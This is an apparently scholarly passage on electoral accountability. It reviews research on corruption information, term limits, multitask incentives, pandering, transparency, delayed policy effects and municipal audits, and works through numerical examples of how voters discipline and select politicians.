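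Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven studies in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda to test whether news about an incumbent's performance changes how people vote. The teams agreed in advance on what to measure so that they could pool the results. In each study, some voters privately received this news shortly before an election. Pooled results from the five countries other than India showed no detectable effect on the vote, whether the news was better or worse than voters had expected. Specialists consulted beforehand had predicted strong effects.

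In *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020), Trevor Incerti combined the results of experiments on corruption. In field experiments, where people learn about real politicians and then vote, information about corruption had almost no effect on the vote. In survey experiments, where people read about an invented candidate and say how they would vote, it reduced the candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points. Incerti gives reasons to distrust both numbers. People answering a survey know what they ought to say, and they can reject a corrupt candidate without giving up a party or policy they like. In the field, many people never read the leaflets they are given or already know what they say.

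A simple explanation fits both results. Most people dislike corruption, but they also care about other things, and in a real election they have to weigh these against each other. If a voter likes a mayor's party much more than the alternative, news of two violations won't change her vote, even if she believes it.

The field experiments leave open whether information works better when everyone has it. Grossman and colleagues note that voters may need to know what others know before they can agree on a standard, as Ferejohn's divided electorate must do to regain control. Broadcast audits create this shared knowledge better than leaflets do. Public screenings of candidate debates in Sierra Leone raised the vote share of the best performers by 3.5 points, and a Facebook campaign in Mexico seemed to work best when it reached a large share of the people in an area. But these are single studies,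 and radio also reaches far more people than leaflets do, so it is hard to tell whether broadcasts work because voters know that others heard them or because more voters hear them.

A null effect on votes is also weak evidence about deterrence. A politician who expects to be found out may behave well, leaving no scandal for voters to punish. Leaflet experiments test what happens when voters get unexpected news once, whereas the newspaper coverage that Snyder and Strömberg studied changed how representatives behaved because it was permanent and the representatives knew it. But politicians may respond to exposure in ways that don't help voters. In the Philippines, according to a study that Grossman and colleagues cite, they responded by buying more votes.

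### How much elections discipline politicians

Term limits let researchers measure how much existing elections discipline politicians, because a governor in her last permitted term does the same job without the incentive of re-election. Timothy Besley and Anne Case used this approach to study American governors from 1950 to 1986 in a second 1995 paper, *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* When a term limit prevented a Democratic governor from running again, taxes and spending rose and state income fell. Republican governors showed no such pattern.

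Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of 476 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent less money than those who couldn't. The difference was larger where voters had less access to information and the courts were weaker. Voters need information to punish corrupt mayors, but where the press and courts are strong, mayors in their last term probably also steal less because they fear exposure and prosecution, which would leave less theft for the prospect of reelection to prevent.

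Comparing first and second terms mixes discipline with selection, because second-term politicians have already won re-election and are probably better on average. *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) describes how others have tried to separate the two. Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who later won re-election, so that both groups were good enough to be re-elected. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) uses the fact that some American states allow governors one term and others two. First-term governors who can run again and those who cannot have each won one election and differ only in incentives, so comparing them isolates discipline. Governors in their last permitted term have the same incentives whether it is their first or second, so comparing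 them measures selection. Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, both when governors could run again and when they had already won re-election. The two effects appeared to be about the same size.

These comparisons probably understate discipline somewhat, because a governor in her last term may still have some reason to please voters. She may want to be a senator, or may care about her party's next candidate.

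Aruoba and colleagues estimated a complete model for American governors with a two-term limit, using approval ratings to measure performance. As in Besley's model, good governors always work hard and bad ones do so only to win re-election, but here luck affects both performance and the election result. In a simple comparison, approval did not differ significantly between first and second terms, because discipline raises it in first terms, selection raises it in second terms, and these effects nearly cancel out.

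In the model, about 52 percent of governors are good, and the chance of a second term leads 27 percent of the bad ones to work hard in their first. Voters' welfare is 4.2 percent higher than it would be if governors could serve only one term, and about two thirds of the gain comes from this discipline. Aruoba and colleagues then calculated what would happen if voters could see effort directly.

| Setting | Bad governors who work hard in their first term | All governors who work hard in their first term | Voters' welfare compared with present two-term limit |
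|---|---|---|---|
| One term only | 0% | 52% | −4.0% |
| Two terms, effort hidden (present) | 27% | 65% | 0 |
| Two terms, effort fully visible | 42% | 72% | +0.5% |
| Two terms, effort fully visible, no luck in elections | 100% | 100% | +4.8% |

Perfect information about effort adds only half a percent to welfare if election results remain partly random. Luck in elections favors incumbents on average, but a bad governor may win and a hard-working one may lose. Better information also weakens selection, as discipline does in Besley's model. Information becomes valuable when the vote depends on it. In the last row of the table, voters see everything and vote on nothing else, so every governor works hard in her first term.

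Eliminating luck in elections has a drawback, because every governor then wins a second term and the bad ones stop working once they have it. If all bad governors worked hard in their first term but luck still removed some of them, welfare would be 6.8 percent higher than it is now, because newcomers who work hard would replace the losers.

Other estimates suggest that term limits and term length matter about as much. Holger Sieg and Chamna Yoon (2017) used a model in which governors differ in ideology and competence, and found that a two-term limit generally leaves voters worse off than no limit, by up to 6 percent. In Argentina's Congress, which twice assigned terms of different lengths by lot, legislators with longer terms worked harder, apparently because they had more time to benefit from the results.

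The weakest point in the estimates for governors is the measure of performance, approval ratings. These have the advantage of covering everything voters care about, unlike growth or taxes alone. But if voters in oil states approve of governors for an oil boom, the model may count the boom as good performance. Partisans who approve of anyone from their own party add another kind of error. The 27 percent is therefore an estimate of the share of bad governors who work hard to look good to voters. How much voters benefit from that work depends on how closely approval follows what governors do.

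## When voters see some results and not others

In the formula for noise, the incumbent has one job, and luck can only reduce her effort on it. A real government does many jobs, and voters see some of the results much more clearly than others. Passengers know within minutes that a train is late, but they may never learn whether anyone inspected the bridges. An incumbent who wants another term has a reason to shift effort from inspecting bridges to keeping trains on time, even if voters care more about the bridges.

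Economists call this a *multitask* problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed it in 1991 for employees whose employers can measure only part of their work. Teachers paid by test scores will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on everything else, so a school may do better with flat salaries. Susanne Lohmann and Scott Ashworth later applied the idea to elections. In Lohmann's model, politicians serve several groups of voters and favor the groups that watch them most closely, even when everyone else loses more than the favored groups gain.

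### One clear task and one obscure task

Suppose an incumbent works on two tasks. Each result is the sum of her effort on that task, her ability, which is the same for both, and noise. The variance is 1 for ability, 1 for the noise in the first result and 9 for the noise in the second. The burden of effort a on either task is a²/2, so on each task she raises a until it equals her benefit from one more unit of effort.

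1. Voters subtract the effort they expected from each result. They then estimate her ability by averaging their earlier opinion and the two results, each weighted by one divided by its variance. The weights are 1, 1 and 1/9, or about 47, 47 and 5 percent of the total.
2. One more unit of effort therefore raises their estimate by 0.47 on the clear task and by 0.05 on the obscure one.
3. Before the term begins, the estimate that voters will later reach follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.73. In an even race, raising it by a small amount raises her chance of winning by 0.399/0.73, or 0.55, times that amount.
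4. If re-election is worth B, she puts 0.47 × 0.55 × B = 0.26B into the clear task and 0.05 × 0.55 × B = 0.03B into the obscure one.

The efforts are in a ratio of nine to one, the inverse of the ratio of the noise variances. The same rule holds for any two variances. If voters saw both results as clearly as the first, she would put 0.16B into each task. The extra noise in the second result reduces her total effort by only about a tenth, but most of the rest goes to the task that voters see well.

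| Noise variance, first task | Noise variance, second task | Effort on first task | Effort on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.09B | 0.09B |
| 1 | 9 | 0.26B | 0.03B |
| 0.25 | 9 | 0.35B | 0.01B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16B | 0.16B |

In the first three rows, voters see the second task equally badly, but effort on it falls by almost 90% as their view of the first task improves. Once voters can judge the incumbent's ability from the first task, they give little weight to the noisy signal from the second. Better statistics on one part of a government's work can therefore make the rest of its work worse.

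This effect is weaker when the tasks need different skills. If voters want both skills but can't infer one from results on the other task, the incumbent puts 0.26B into the clear task and 0.05B into the obscure one. Clearer news about the first task then takes little effort away from the second.

In the example so far, an election never makes the incumbent do less on the obscure task, because without one she would do nothing. That changes if she must divide one unit of working time between the two tasks, with the same burdens as before. Without an election, she splits it evenly. With an election and B equal to 2, she shifts time until the difference between her two efforts equals the difference between what they win her, which is 0.46. She then spends 0.73 on the clear task and 0.27 on the obscure one, almost half what she would spend on it without an election. If B is above about 4.3, she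 drops the obscure task altogether. Voters may still want the election because it helps them find abler officials, but it doesn't increase the total work she does.

All of this can happen without voters making a mistake. They might do better if they could promise in advance to give the clear result less weight, much as the school might do better with flat salaries. But on election day, a voter who wants the abler candidate has no reason to ignore her best evidence.

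### Growth, famine and airport security

Ashworth's 2012 review of accountability models uses the example of short-run growth and global warming. Voters see this year's growth before they vote, but they learn little about how well a government has dealt with the climate, partly because most of the results come after the vote. An incumbent who wants to look competent will concentrate on growth, which voters can judge better, even if they care a great deal about the climate.

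Anandi Mani and Sharun Mukand (2007) use a similar model to explain why democracies are good at preventing famines but often tolerate chronic malnutrition. Everyone can see a famine and the government's failure to stop it. A child's poor growth may come from illness, bad water or poverty at home, so voters learn much less from it about the government's competence. Malnutrition may therefore get less attention even when it does more harm in total.

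Voters may also see public spending but not its effect on the deficit. In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, an official spends on particular interest groups to show that she shares their concerns. If voters cannot see the effect on the deficit, an official facing re-election runs a larger deficit than one who is not. If they can see it, and don't already know how inclined she is to spend, the election may make her more careful with money.

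Some bias toward visible work can be good for voters. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2007) studied counterterrorism, where voters can see guards at airports but not the work of intelligence agencies. He found that elected governments devote more of their spending to visible measures than is ideal. But voters may be right to encourage this overspending if the money would otherwise go to the government's own projects.

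Suppose the government spends money on guards, which voters can see, and on intelligence, which they can't, and the protection voters get from each is the square root of what is spent on it. Left to itself, the government spends 1 on each, so voters get 2 units of protection. The threat of removal can make it spend another 4, but only on guards, which raises protection to √5 + √1, or about 3.2 units. Splitting the same total evenly would have given voters about 3.5, but they are still much better off than before. If the government had instead paid for the extra guards by cutting intelligence, protection would have fallen below 2.

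### Disaster relief and prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters reward visible and less visible work differently. It compared county votes for the president's party in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each. Relief spending deals with damage already done, for example by paying farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending covers measures such as flood defenses, training and emergency plans. The analysis allows for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

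Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per resident raised the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, and an estimated $27,000 of relief gained the party one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and wear. The margin of error on the total runs from about $3 to $27, so even the lowest figure is more than the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the best project that the government passed over would probably return less.

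Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from 11 cents per dollar of damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents to 5 cents per dollar of relief, even counting a large program for firefighters that began around the time of the September 11 attacks. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters give presidents hardly any reason to prevent disasters and that this helps explain why governments do so little to prevent them.

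They also tried to find out why voters respond this way. Voters did not reward projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the delay does not seem to be the whole explanation. The largest projects earned no reward either. The clearest difference was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for the community, such as clearing debris.

In a 2012 review, Ashworth objects to treating the pattern as a failure by voters. Voters in the two-task model are patient and reason correctly, yet they also respond strongly to work they can judge and weakly to work they can't. The county results therefore can't show whether voters undervalue prevention or just learn little from it. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita warn more generally that politicians adjust to the voters they have, but this matters less here because Healy and Malhotra also measured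 what governments spent and what the spending achieved.

The finding about direct payments fits Ashworth's explanation less well. If voters used relief to judge competence, quick debris removal should have counted too. Voters may simply have liked receiving money. A disaster could also have shown voters how well the government had prepared, like the hurricane in the example by Ashworth and colleagues. But Healy and Malhotra found no sign that earlier preparedness spending helped the president's party more where a disaster then caused damage, though another party had sometimes taken office in between.

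Presidents have the same weak incentive to invest in prevention whether voters can't judge it or just prefer cash, so the argument that governments underinvest holds either way. The remedy is less clear, because an independent inspector who publishes ratings of flood defenses might help if voters can't judge prevention but would change little if they just prefer cash.

### Following opinion against better knowledge

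In the cases so far, voters lacked information about some of the government's work. They may also not know which policy is right, and an incumbent may then choose a policy for its popularity even though she knows it is wrong. Political scientists call this *pandering*. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modeled it in 2001, and a simplified version of their argument follows.

Voters think the popular policy has a 70 percent chance of being right. Half of all leaders are able and always know which policy is right. The rest rely on advice that is right 80 percent of the time. Voters want an able leader, and the challenger has an even chance of being one.

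Suppose voters expect every leader to act on her information. Able leaders then choose the unpopular policy 30 percent of the time. Less able leaders choose it 38 percent of the time, because they sometimes do so by mistake. An unpopular choice therefore lowers the chance that the leader is able from 50 percent to 44, and a popular choice raises it to 53. If voters learn nothing more before the election, they keep a leader who made the popular choice and remove one who didn't. If they learn which policy was right, they keep a leader who chose it and remove one who didn't.

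Now take a less able leader whose advice favors the unpopular policy. She should believe the policy has a 63 percent chance of being right. Let q be the chance that the truth comes out before the vote. If she follows her advice, she wins with probability 0.63q. If she follows public opinion, she wins if the truth stays hidden or if it comes out and the public was right, so her probability of winning is (1 − q) + 0.37q. Following her advice gives her the better chance only if q is above 79 percent. Even for an able leader, who is certain that the public is wrong, choosing the unpopular policy gives the better chance only if q is above 50 percent.

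An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2011) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". Only a leader who makes the unpopular choice needs the evidence to arrive in time.

Not every leader will give in to public opinion. If all the less able ones did, voters would take an unpopular choice as a sign of ability, and less able leaders would then be tempted to make one. Canes-Wrone and colleagues find that a leader may even choose an unpopular policy that she believes is wrong.

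Pandering also depends on a close race, because the popularity of the leader's choice decides the election only when the two candidates have similar reputations. If the challenger in the example had only a 40 percent chance of being able, voters would keep the leader after either choice unless events proved her wrong, so she would do best to follow her advice. If the challenger had a 54 percent chance, the leader would lose unless events proved her right, and she would again do best to follow her advice.

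### When elected officials do worse than unelected ones

Leaders in the example above pander to look able, but in Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) they pander to look as if they share the voters' aims. Every official knows which of two actions is right for voters, but only some want what voters want. The model has two terms with an election between them. The outcome depends on how much an official values staying in office compared with getting her way now, and on q, the chance that voters learn before the election whether her action was right.

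If officials value office more than getting their way and q is zero, they all take the popular action, including those who share the voters' aims and know that it is wrong. Voters get bad decisions and learn nothing about whom they have elected. If officials value getting their way more, they do what they want, and voters can use their choices to remove some of those who don't share the voters' aims.

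The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two when the popular action is right 60 percent of the time and 70 percent of officials share the voters' aims.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An official who never faces re-election | 1.40 |
| An elected official who values office twice as much as getting her way, q = 0 | 1.30 |
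| The same official, q = 30% | 1.51 |
| The same official, q = 60% | 1.70 |
| An elected official who values getting her way more than office, q = 0 | 1.44 |

When q is zero, the truth has no chance of coming out, and the election makes the first decision worse without improving the second. An unelected official, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, does better. A referendum would be best if the public were more likely to be right than officials were to be well-intentioned. In this case, an elected official who cares mainly about holding office is never the best of the three options.

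How quickly the truth must come out to prevent pandering depends on how much the official values office. Let w be the value she places on staying in office divided by the value she places on getting her way now. Complete pandering remains possible as long as w(1 − 2q) is greater than 1, which means q below 25 percent if w = 2. Once wq is greater than 1, or q is above 50 percent in the same example, there is an equilibrium in which every official takes the right action in the first term. Officials still try to please voters in that equilibrium, but they act on what voters are likely to know by election day. Between these levels, only some of the officials who don't share the voters' aims behave well.

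A strong wish to stay in office is useful only if the truth comes out, and otherwise does harm. This result depends partly on the model ending after two terms. If each official faces a successor who also wants re-election, Maskin and Tirole find that officials no longer always behave well in their first term, though a chance of exposure still improves their conduct.

Pandering can also keep officials ignorant, because an official who plans to follow public opinion needs polls rather than expert advice. Maskin and Tirole show that elected officials have less incentive than unelected ones to find out which action is right, and conclude that highly technical decisions may be better left to officials who don't face voters. They also suggest that independent evaluators, such as the auditors who report to the US Congress, can make elections work better by raising q. The evaluators should probably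 be unelected, because elected evaluators would have the same reason to tell voters what they want to hear.

### Seeing the decision but not the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that letting voters see more of how governments decide can leave them worse off. In its model, seeing the consequences of a decision helps voters, but letting voters see the decision itself may lead officials to ignore what they know.

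Suppose a minister chooses between plans A and B. Each is right half the time, depending on conditions voters can't see. Half of all ministers are able. An able minister always recognizes conditions that call for A, but has to guess when conditions call for B. A less able minister always guesses. Ministers don't know whether they are able, and each wants voters to think she is able.

If voters see only whether the plan succeeded, their estimate of the chance that she is able rises to 60 percent after a success and falls to 33 percent after a failure. She therefore wants the plan to succeed, so she follows her own judgment, and it succeeds five times in eight.

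If voters also see which plan she chose, they can work out which one was right.

| Plan chosen | Right plan | Chance that the minister is able |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 67% |
| A | B | 50% |
| B | B | 50% |
| B | A | 0% |

A makes her look at least as good as B does, whichever plan turns out to be right. When her judgment favors B, she believes B is twice as likely as A to be right. But choosing B would give her an expected reputation of 33 percent, compared with 56 percent for A, so she chooses A. Since every minister now chooses A, the plan succeeds only half the time, and voters learn nothing about which ministers are able.

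The problem arises only when one decision looks much cleverer than the other. If an able minister could recognize conditions that call for B at least 75 percent of the time, she would follow her judgment even if voters could see her decision. Seeing it would then help them pick better ministers without distorting what ministers decide. Prat gives an exact condition of this kind for the general model and shows that voters should want to see decisions when it holds and keep them secret when it fails, although they would always gain by looking once a decision has been made.

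In this model, fear of failure keeps officials honest, so voters can safely see more of the decisions when they are more likely to see the consequences. Prat points out that in politics, voters often see a decision before they can see its consequences. For example, the main provisions of a health reform are public at once, while its effects take years to appear. He notes that Sweden, which has one of the strongest traditions of open government, releases working papers only after the government has carried out the decision.

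His evidence from outside politics is suggestive at most. American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, earned lower returns than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly results. But the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

Seeing consequences doesn't always help voters either. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden consider decisions in which one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose engineers think a dam has a 10 percent chance of failing. Evacuating the valley needlessly would do 1 unit of harm, and staying when the dam fails would do 100. The expected harm is 10 from staying and 0.9 from evacuating, so the mayor should evacuate. But if voters reward her only for having been right, she won't order an evacuation, because staying is right 90 percent of the time. Voters would need to judge her by whether the risk was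 worth taking, which they can't do from the outcome alone.

### Better-informed voters who end up worse off

In both pandering and Prat's result, officials distort their decisions to look good. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that voters can lose from better information even when good conduct always helps an incumbent's chances. Their model has moderates, who always choose the policy that voters want, and extremists, who prefer a policy some distance away. An extremist in the first of two terms can compromise to improve her chances of re-election.

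If voters see an incumbent's policy exactly, a partial compromise doesn't help her win re-election, because any policy short of what they want reveals that she isn't a moderate. She either imitates a moderate completely or does as she likes and loses office. If voters see only how well off they are, which also depends on luck, each small step toward their preferred policy slightly improves her chances of re-election, so she compromises partway.

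The table shows voters' losses, measured by the squared distance between the policy they get and the one they want. In the case shown, half of all politicians are moderates, and extremists prefer policies 0.8 away from the voters' own. Voters and politicians put the same weight on the second term.

| Weight on the second term | What an extremist does if voters see the policy | Voters' loss if they see the policy | Voters' loss if they see only their own welfare |
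|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | As she likes | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 40% | Imitates a moderate | 0.13 | 0.22 |

With these numbers, an extremist who faces informed voters starts to imitate a moderate when the weight on the second term reaches about 29 percent. Below that level, information makes her give up on re-election, and voters lose the partial compromise they would otherwise have had. Voters become very good at removing extremists, but only after a full term of extreme policy. Above it, they gain much more from information than they lose.

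Information can also hurt voters when the second term has nearly all the weight. If voters see policy in the first term, every extremist then hides completely, so voters can't tell whom to remove. In this example the harm is negligible, because extremists also compromise almost completely when voters are uninformed, which leaves those voters with little evidence about whom to remove.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita find a similar result when politicians choose how hard to work. As in Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, an incumbent works harder if voters can't see her effort. Voters are therefore better off not seeing it if effort makes differences in ability more visible, or at least doesn't hide them. If effort makes up for a lack of ability, voters who can't see it get more work out of her but find it harder to pick the abler candidate.

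A stronger interest in politics can lead voters to pay less attention to a campaign. *The Voters' Curses* (Prato and Wolton 2015) models a campaign in which candidates propose either a reform or the status quo. Only competent politicians can make the reform work, and a voter has to pay attention to learn what each candidate proposes. If she has little to gain from reform, she barely follows the campaign, and competent candidates don't find it worthwhile to propose one. If she has a lot to gain, reform becomes so popular that incompetent candidates propose it too. She then learns less about a candidate's competence from a promise of reform, so she pays less attention. The best outcome, in which only competent candidates propose reform, requires that she have a moderate amount to gain.

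## Results that arrive after the vote

Climate policy is hard for voters to judge partly because most of its effects come after the next election. This delay is a separate problem from noise and short memories. Better statistics can reduce noise, and perfect recall would stop voters from giving the election year too much weight, as they tend to do, but neither would let them react to effects that haven't happened yet.

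### The share that appears in time

Suppose an incumbent makes a decision at the start of her term, and a share s of its full effect has appeared by election day. One more unit of effort then raises the result that voters judge by s units instead of one. In an even race, her incentive becomes

C′(a) = s × B × 0.399/√(σθ² + σε²),

which is the earlier formula multiplied by s. Many effects build up quickly at first and then more slowly. If they follow an exponential curve, the share that has appeared after t years is 1 − e^(−t/T). T is the time constant, the number of years it takes for 63 percent of the effect to appear.

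| Time constant | Decision at the start of a four-year term | Decision halfway through a four-year term | Decision at the start of an eight-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 86% | 63% | 98% |
| 5 years | 55% | 33% | 80% |
| 10 years | 33% | 18% | 55% |
| 20 years | 18% | 10% | 33% |
| 50 years | 8% | 4% | 15% |

Doubling the length of the term nearly doubles the share for the slowest policies, but voters then get to choose half as often.

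Delay and noise compound each other. In the earlier yes-or-no example, good conduct raises the outcome by one unit and misconduct brings a gain worth a tenth of re-election. When noise equals the spread of ability, the incumbent behaves well as long as the time constant is below about nine years. When noise is three times the spread, the limit is about two and a half years.

The formula assumes that only the effect of the incumbent's decision is late, while her ability shows at once in the daily running of the government. If the whole result were late and there were no noise, voters could scale up what they saw, just as Ferejohn's voters could halve their cutoff and lose nothing. With noise, scaling up the result also magnifies the luck in it. If 18 percent of the result has appeared and the noise equals the spread of ability, voters are in the same position as if the whole result had appeared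 with noise five and a half times the spread. The incumbent then keeps about a quarter of the incentive she would have without the delay, so the formula's 18 percent is slightly too low in that case.

Many long-term policies also have early costs. If voters pay the whole cost before the election, a project improves the results they judge only if its total return is more than 1/s times its cost, where s is the share of the return that arrives by then. That threshold is 1.16 times the cost with a time constant of 2 years and 5.5 times with 20 years. In the 20-year case, a project that returns four times its cost would still look like a loss on election day.

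### Inherited results

The part of an incumbent's effect that arrives after the election shows up in someone else's term. Suppose the result in each term is s times the current incumbent's ability plus 1 − s times her predecessor's, with no luck involved. Voters who don't know the predecessor's ability have the same problem as voters with a noisy signal. They keep 99 percent of the gain from selection if s is 86 percent, 71 percent if s is 50 percent, and only 21 percent if s is 18 percent.

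At 18 percent, the predecessor practically decides the election. If the predecessor's ability was one spread above average, voters who judge the incumbent by the total result will keep her unless her ability is more than four and a half spreads below average. If the predecessor was equally far below average, they will remove almost any incumbent. In a country where two parties alternate and most effects arrive one term late, voters would mainly reward each party for the other's work.

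Voters could avoid this if they could measure what each government left behind and subtract it. That is hard from outside government, and every new government has a reason to say it inherited a mess, whether or not it did. An incumbent who makes a good long-term decision gains little from it, and a rival may get the credit.

### Why incumbents neglect the long term

In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, investment has a cost in the first term and no return until the second, so s is zero and the incumbent demands too high a return before she will invest. Suppose that spending an amount i now brings 2√i next term, with no discounting. The best amount to spend is 1, which returns 2. An incumbent who requires a return of 1.80 on the last unit, as in the earlier example without noise, spends only 0.31. Investment falls by 69 percent, but voters lose about 20 percent of the net benefit because she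 still makes the most valuable investments.

She wins no votes by doing this, because voters expect the neglect and allow for it, as they do with extra effort. Bonfiglioli and Gancia think this fits the evidence that voters don't reward loose budgets. They cite Brender and Drazen's study of 74 countries, in which loose fiscal policy reduced an incumbent's chances of re-election.

Bonfiglioli and Gancia extend the model to show that timing causes the problem. They add a second kind of project, which voters also can't observe but whose costs and benefits both arrive before the vote. The incumbent invests the right amount in these projects, because the amount that is best for voters also makes her results look best.

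Limiting politicians to one term would eliminate the bias against long-term projects, since no incumbent could run again. But voters would lose the extra effort politicians make to win re-election, and the chance to keep able incumbents. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find that the limit is worthwhile only if office is very lucrative and long-term policy matters more than politicians' effort and ability. It is never worthwhile if politicians differ enough in ability or if results are noisy enough.

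Voters in this model only want the abler candidate. The conclusion is different if they can set standards and keep to them, as Ferejohn's voters do. Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova's *Policy Myopia* shows that a delay before voters can observe some kinds of investment does not by itself produce a bias toward the short term. The bias appears when electoral control is imperfect or when governments cannot commit tax revenue in advance. Aidt and Dutta's *Policy myopia and economic growth* (2007) describes the bias as second-best, meaning that rational voters tolerate some neglect of the long term. Control is nearly always imperfect in practice, so this result mostly changes the explanation for the bias. Voters who know about a delay can allow for it, but they have trouble when it is combined with noise, hidden choices or standards that they would not enforce.

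### Asking for patience

Delay also gives an incumbent an excuse. In 1982, with unemployment high, Ronald Reagan told Oklahoma's legislature that his economic program would work if people gave it time. A week after signing his health care law in 2010, Barack Obama warned that it would take about four years to implement fully. In *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, Gibbs and Shaver (2026) ask how much voters should trust such appeals, since a leader with a bad policy can make them too.

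1. A competent leader may come up with a sound policy in the first half of her term or in the second. An incompetent one never does.
2. In each half, the leader decides whether to put her policy into effect. She can do so only once.
3. A sound policy has some chance of visible success in each half-term after that. A bad one never succeeds.
4. Voters see whether and when she acted and whether the policy has succeeded, but not whether it is sound.

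Competent leaders act as soon as they have a sound policy and otherwise wait. Incompetent leaders sometimes do nothing and sometimes act on a bad policy, in whatever proportions make them look like unlucky competent leaders.

The table shows a case in which half of all leaders are competent, leaders care only about their reputation, and a competent leader without a sound policy has a 50% chance of finding one in each half-term.

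| Chance that a sound policy succeeds visibly in each half-term | Incompetent leaders who adopt a bad policy | Chance that an adopted policy is sound | Chance that a leader without a visible success is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 88% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 10% | 72% | 51% | 47% |
| 0% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Slow results therefore hide bad policies from voters and also encourage incompetent leaders to adopt more of them. Voters are right to be patient with slow policies, in the sense that a lack of success is weak evidence about a leader, but leaders without a sound policy can exploit that patience.

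Voters can learn something from the timing of a decision, because incompetent leaders prefer to act late, when a lack of success by election day looks less suspicious. In the second row of the table, a policy adopted in the first half of the term has a 67 percent chance of being sound, compared with 50 percent in the second half. In the third row, where results are slow, the chances are much closer, at 52 and 49 percent. Gibbs and Shaver also find that a leader who benefits directly from acting, for example because the policy pleases her supporters, is more likely to adopt a bad one.

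### Audits before and after elections

Information about conduct long past can also arrive too late. Puerto Rico has audited its municipal governments since 1953. Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023), in *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, explain that an autonomous agency, the Office of the Comptroller, audits all 78 municipalities in an order that dates from the 1950s and announces its findings at press conferences. Elections are held every four years and audits generally come three to six years apart, so some reports appear in time for a vote and others just after it, and mayors can't choose which.

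*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) uses the fixed order of audits to compare municipalities between 1987 and 2005. Corruption was considerably lower where the report came out before an election. The comparison is fairly convincing because the fixed order meant a corrupt mayor could not postpone a report. But mayors could also see an audit coming, so the finding mainly concerns how they behave when they expect voters to read the report before voting. Some may also have hidden their corruption better.

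The improvement did not last. In the next round of audits, municipalities that had received a timely report were no less corrupt than the others, even though they had re-elected their mayors more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who are responsive but corruptible. As in Besley's model, an opportunist who expects a timely audit can earn the same clean report as an honest mayor, and voters then re-elect both.

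The audits still gave voters more honest government while the pressure lasted, but that benefit continues only as long as timely audits do. Bobonis and colleagues recommend publishing results shortly before elections and treating an audit program as a long-term commitment.

By contrast, audits in Brazil had a small lasting effect, mostly through penalties other than losing an election. Avis and colleagues found that a past audit there made later legal action 20 percent more likely. Unlike voters, prosecutors can use a report that comes out the week after the vote and charge a mayor who has already left office, so courts are a natural complement to elections when information arrives late.

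A timely audit can also affect neighboring municipalities. The 2023 study of Puerto Rico, which extends the data to 2014, found that when two thirds of a municipality's neighbors had timely audits, violations attributed to its own mayor or vice-mayor rose by about a third. The researchers explain this by peer norms, arguing that where most mayors are corrupt, a mayor's concern for her reputation among her peers can make her more corrupt when her neighbors become less so. Whatever the explanation, the island as a whole gains less than the results in the audited municipalities suggest.

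### Detecting a slow decline

In the cases so far, someone knew what to look for, but a slow decline can stay hidden because each year's change is small compared with the ordinary ups and downs. Suppose a government lets boats catch slightly too many fish, so that the stock falls by d tonnes a year. Scientists survey the stock every year, and each survey has an independent error with standard deviation σ.

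They estimate the trend by fitting a straight line through n yearly surveys. The typical error in the estimated trend, called its standard error, is about σ√(12/n³). It falls quickly as the years pass, because a longer record contains more surveys and also spreads them further apart. By a common convention, a trend is convincing when it is twice its standard error. A decline of d reaches that level after about

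(48σ²/d²)^(1/3) years.

If the surveys are accurate but a bad breeding year leaves fewer fish to breed in the next, yearly shocks to the stock accumulate as a random walk. The wait is then 4σ²/d² years, where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. More frequent surveys would not shorten it, because the best estimate of a random walk's trend depends only on the first and last readings.

| Yearly decline as a share of σ | Wait, independent errors | Loss by then | Wait, accumulating shocks | Loss by then |
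|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 years | 2.1σ | 100 years | 20σ |
| 0.1 | 17 years | 1.7σ | 400 years | 40σ |
| 0.05 | 27 years | 1.3σ | 1,600 years | 80σ |

The waits of 11 and 27 years are optimistic because they assume that the decline is steady, that scientists know when it began and how large the errors are, and that the method of measurement never changes. They also assume that nobody picked the statistic out of a hundred because it happened to be falling. Even under these assumptions, the estimated decline has only an even chance of reaching two standard errors on time, because the formula requires only the average estimate to reach that threshold. Requiring the average to reach three standard errors makes detection likely but lengthens the waits to 14 and 35 years. Detecting a decline also doesn't show who caused it.

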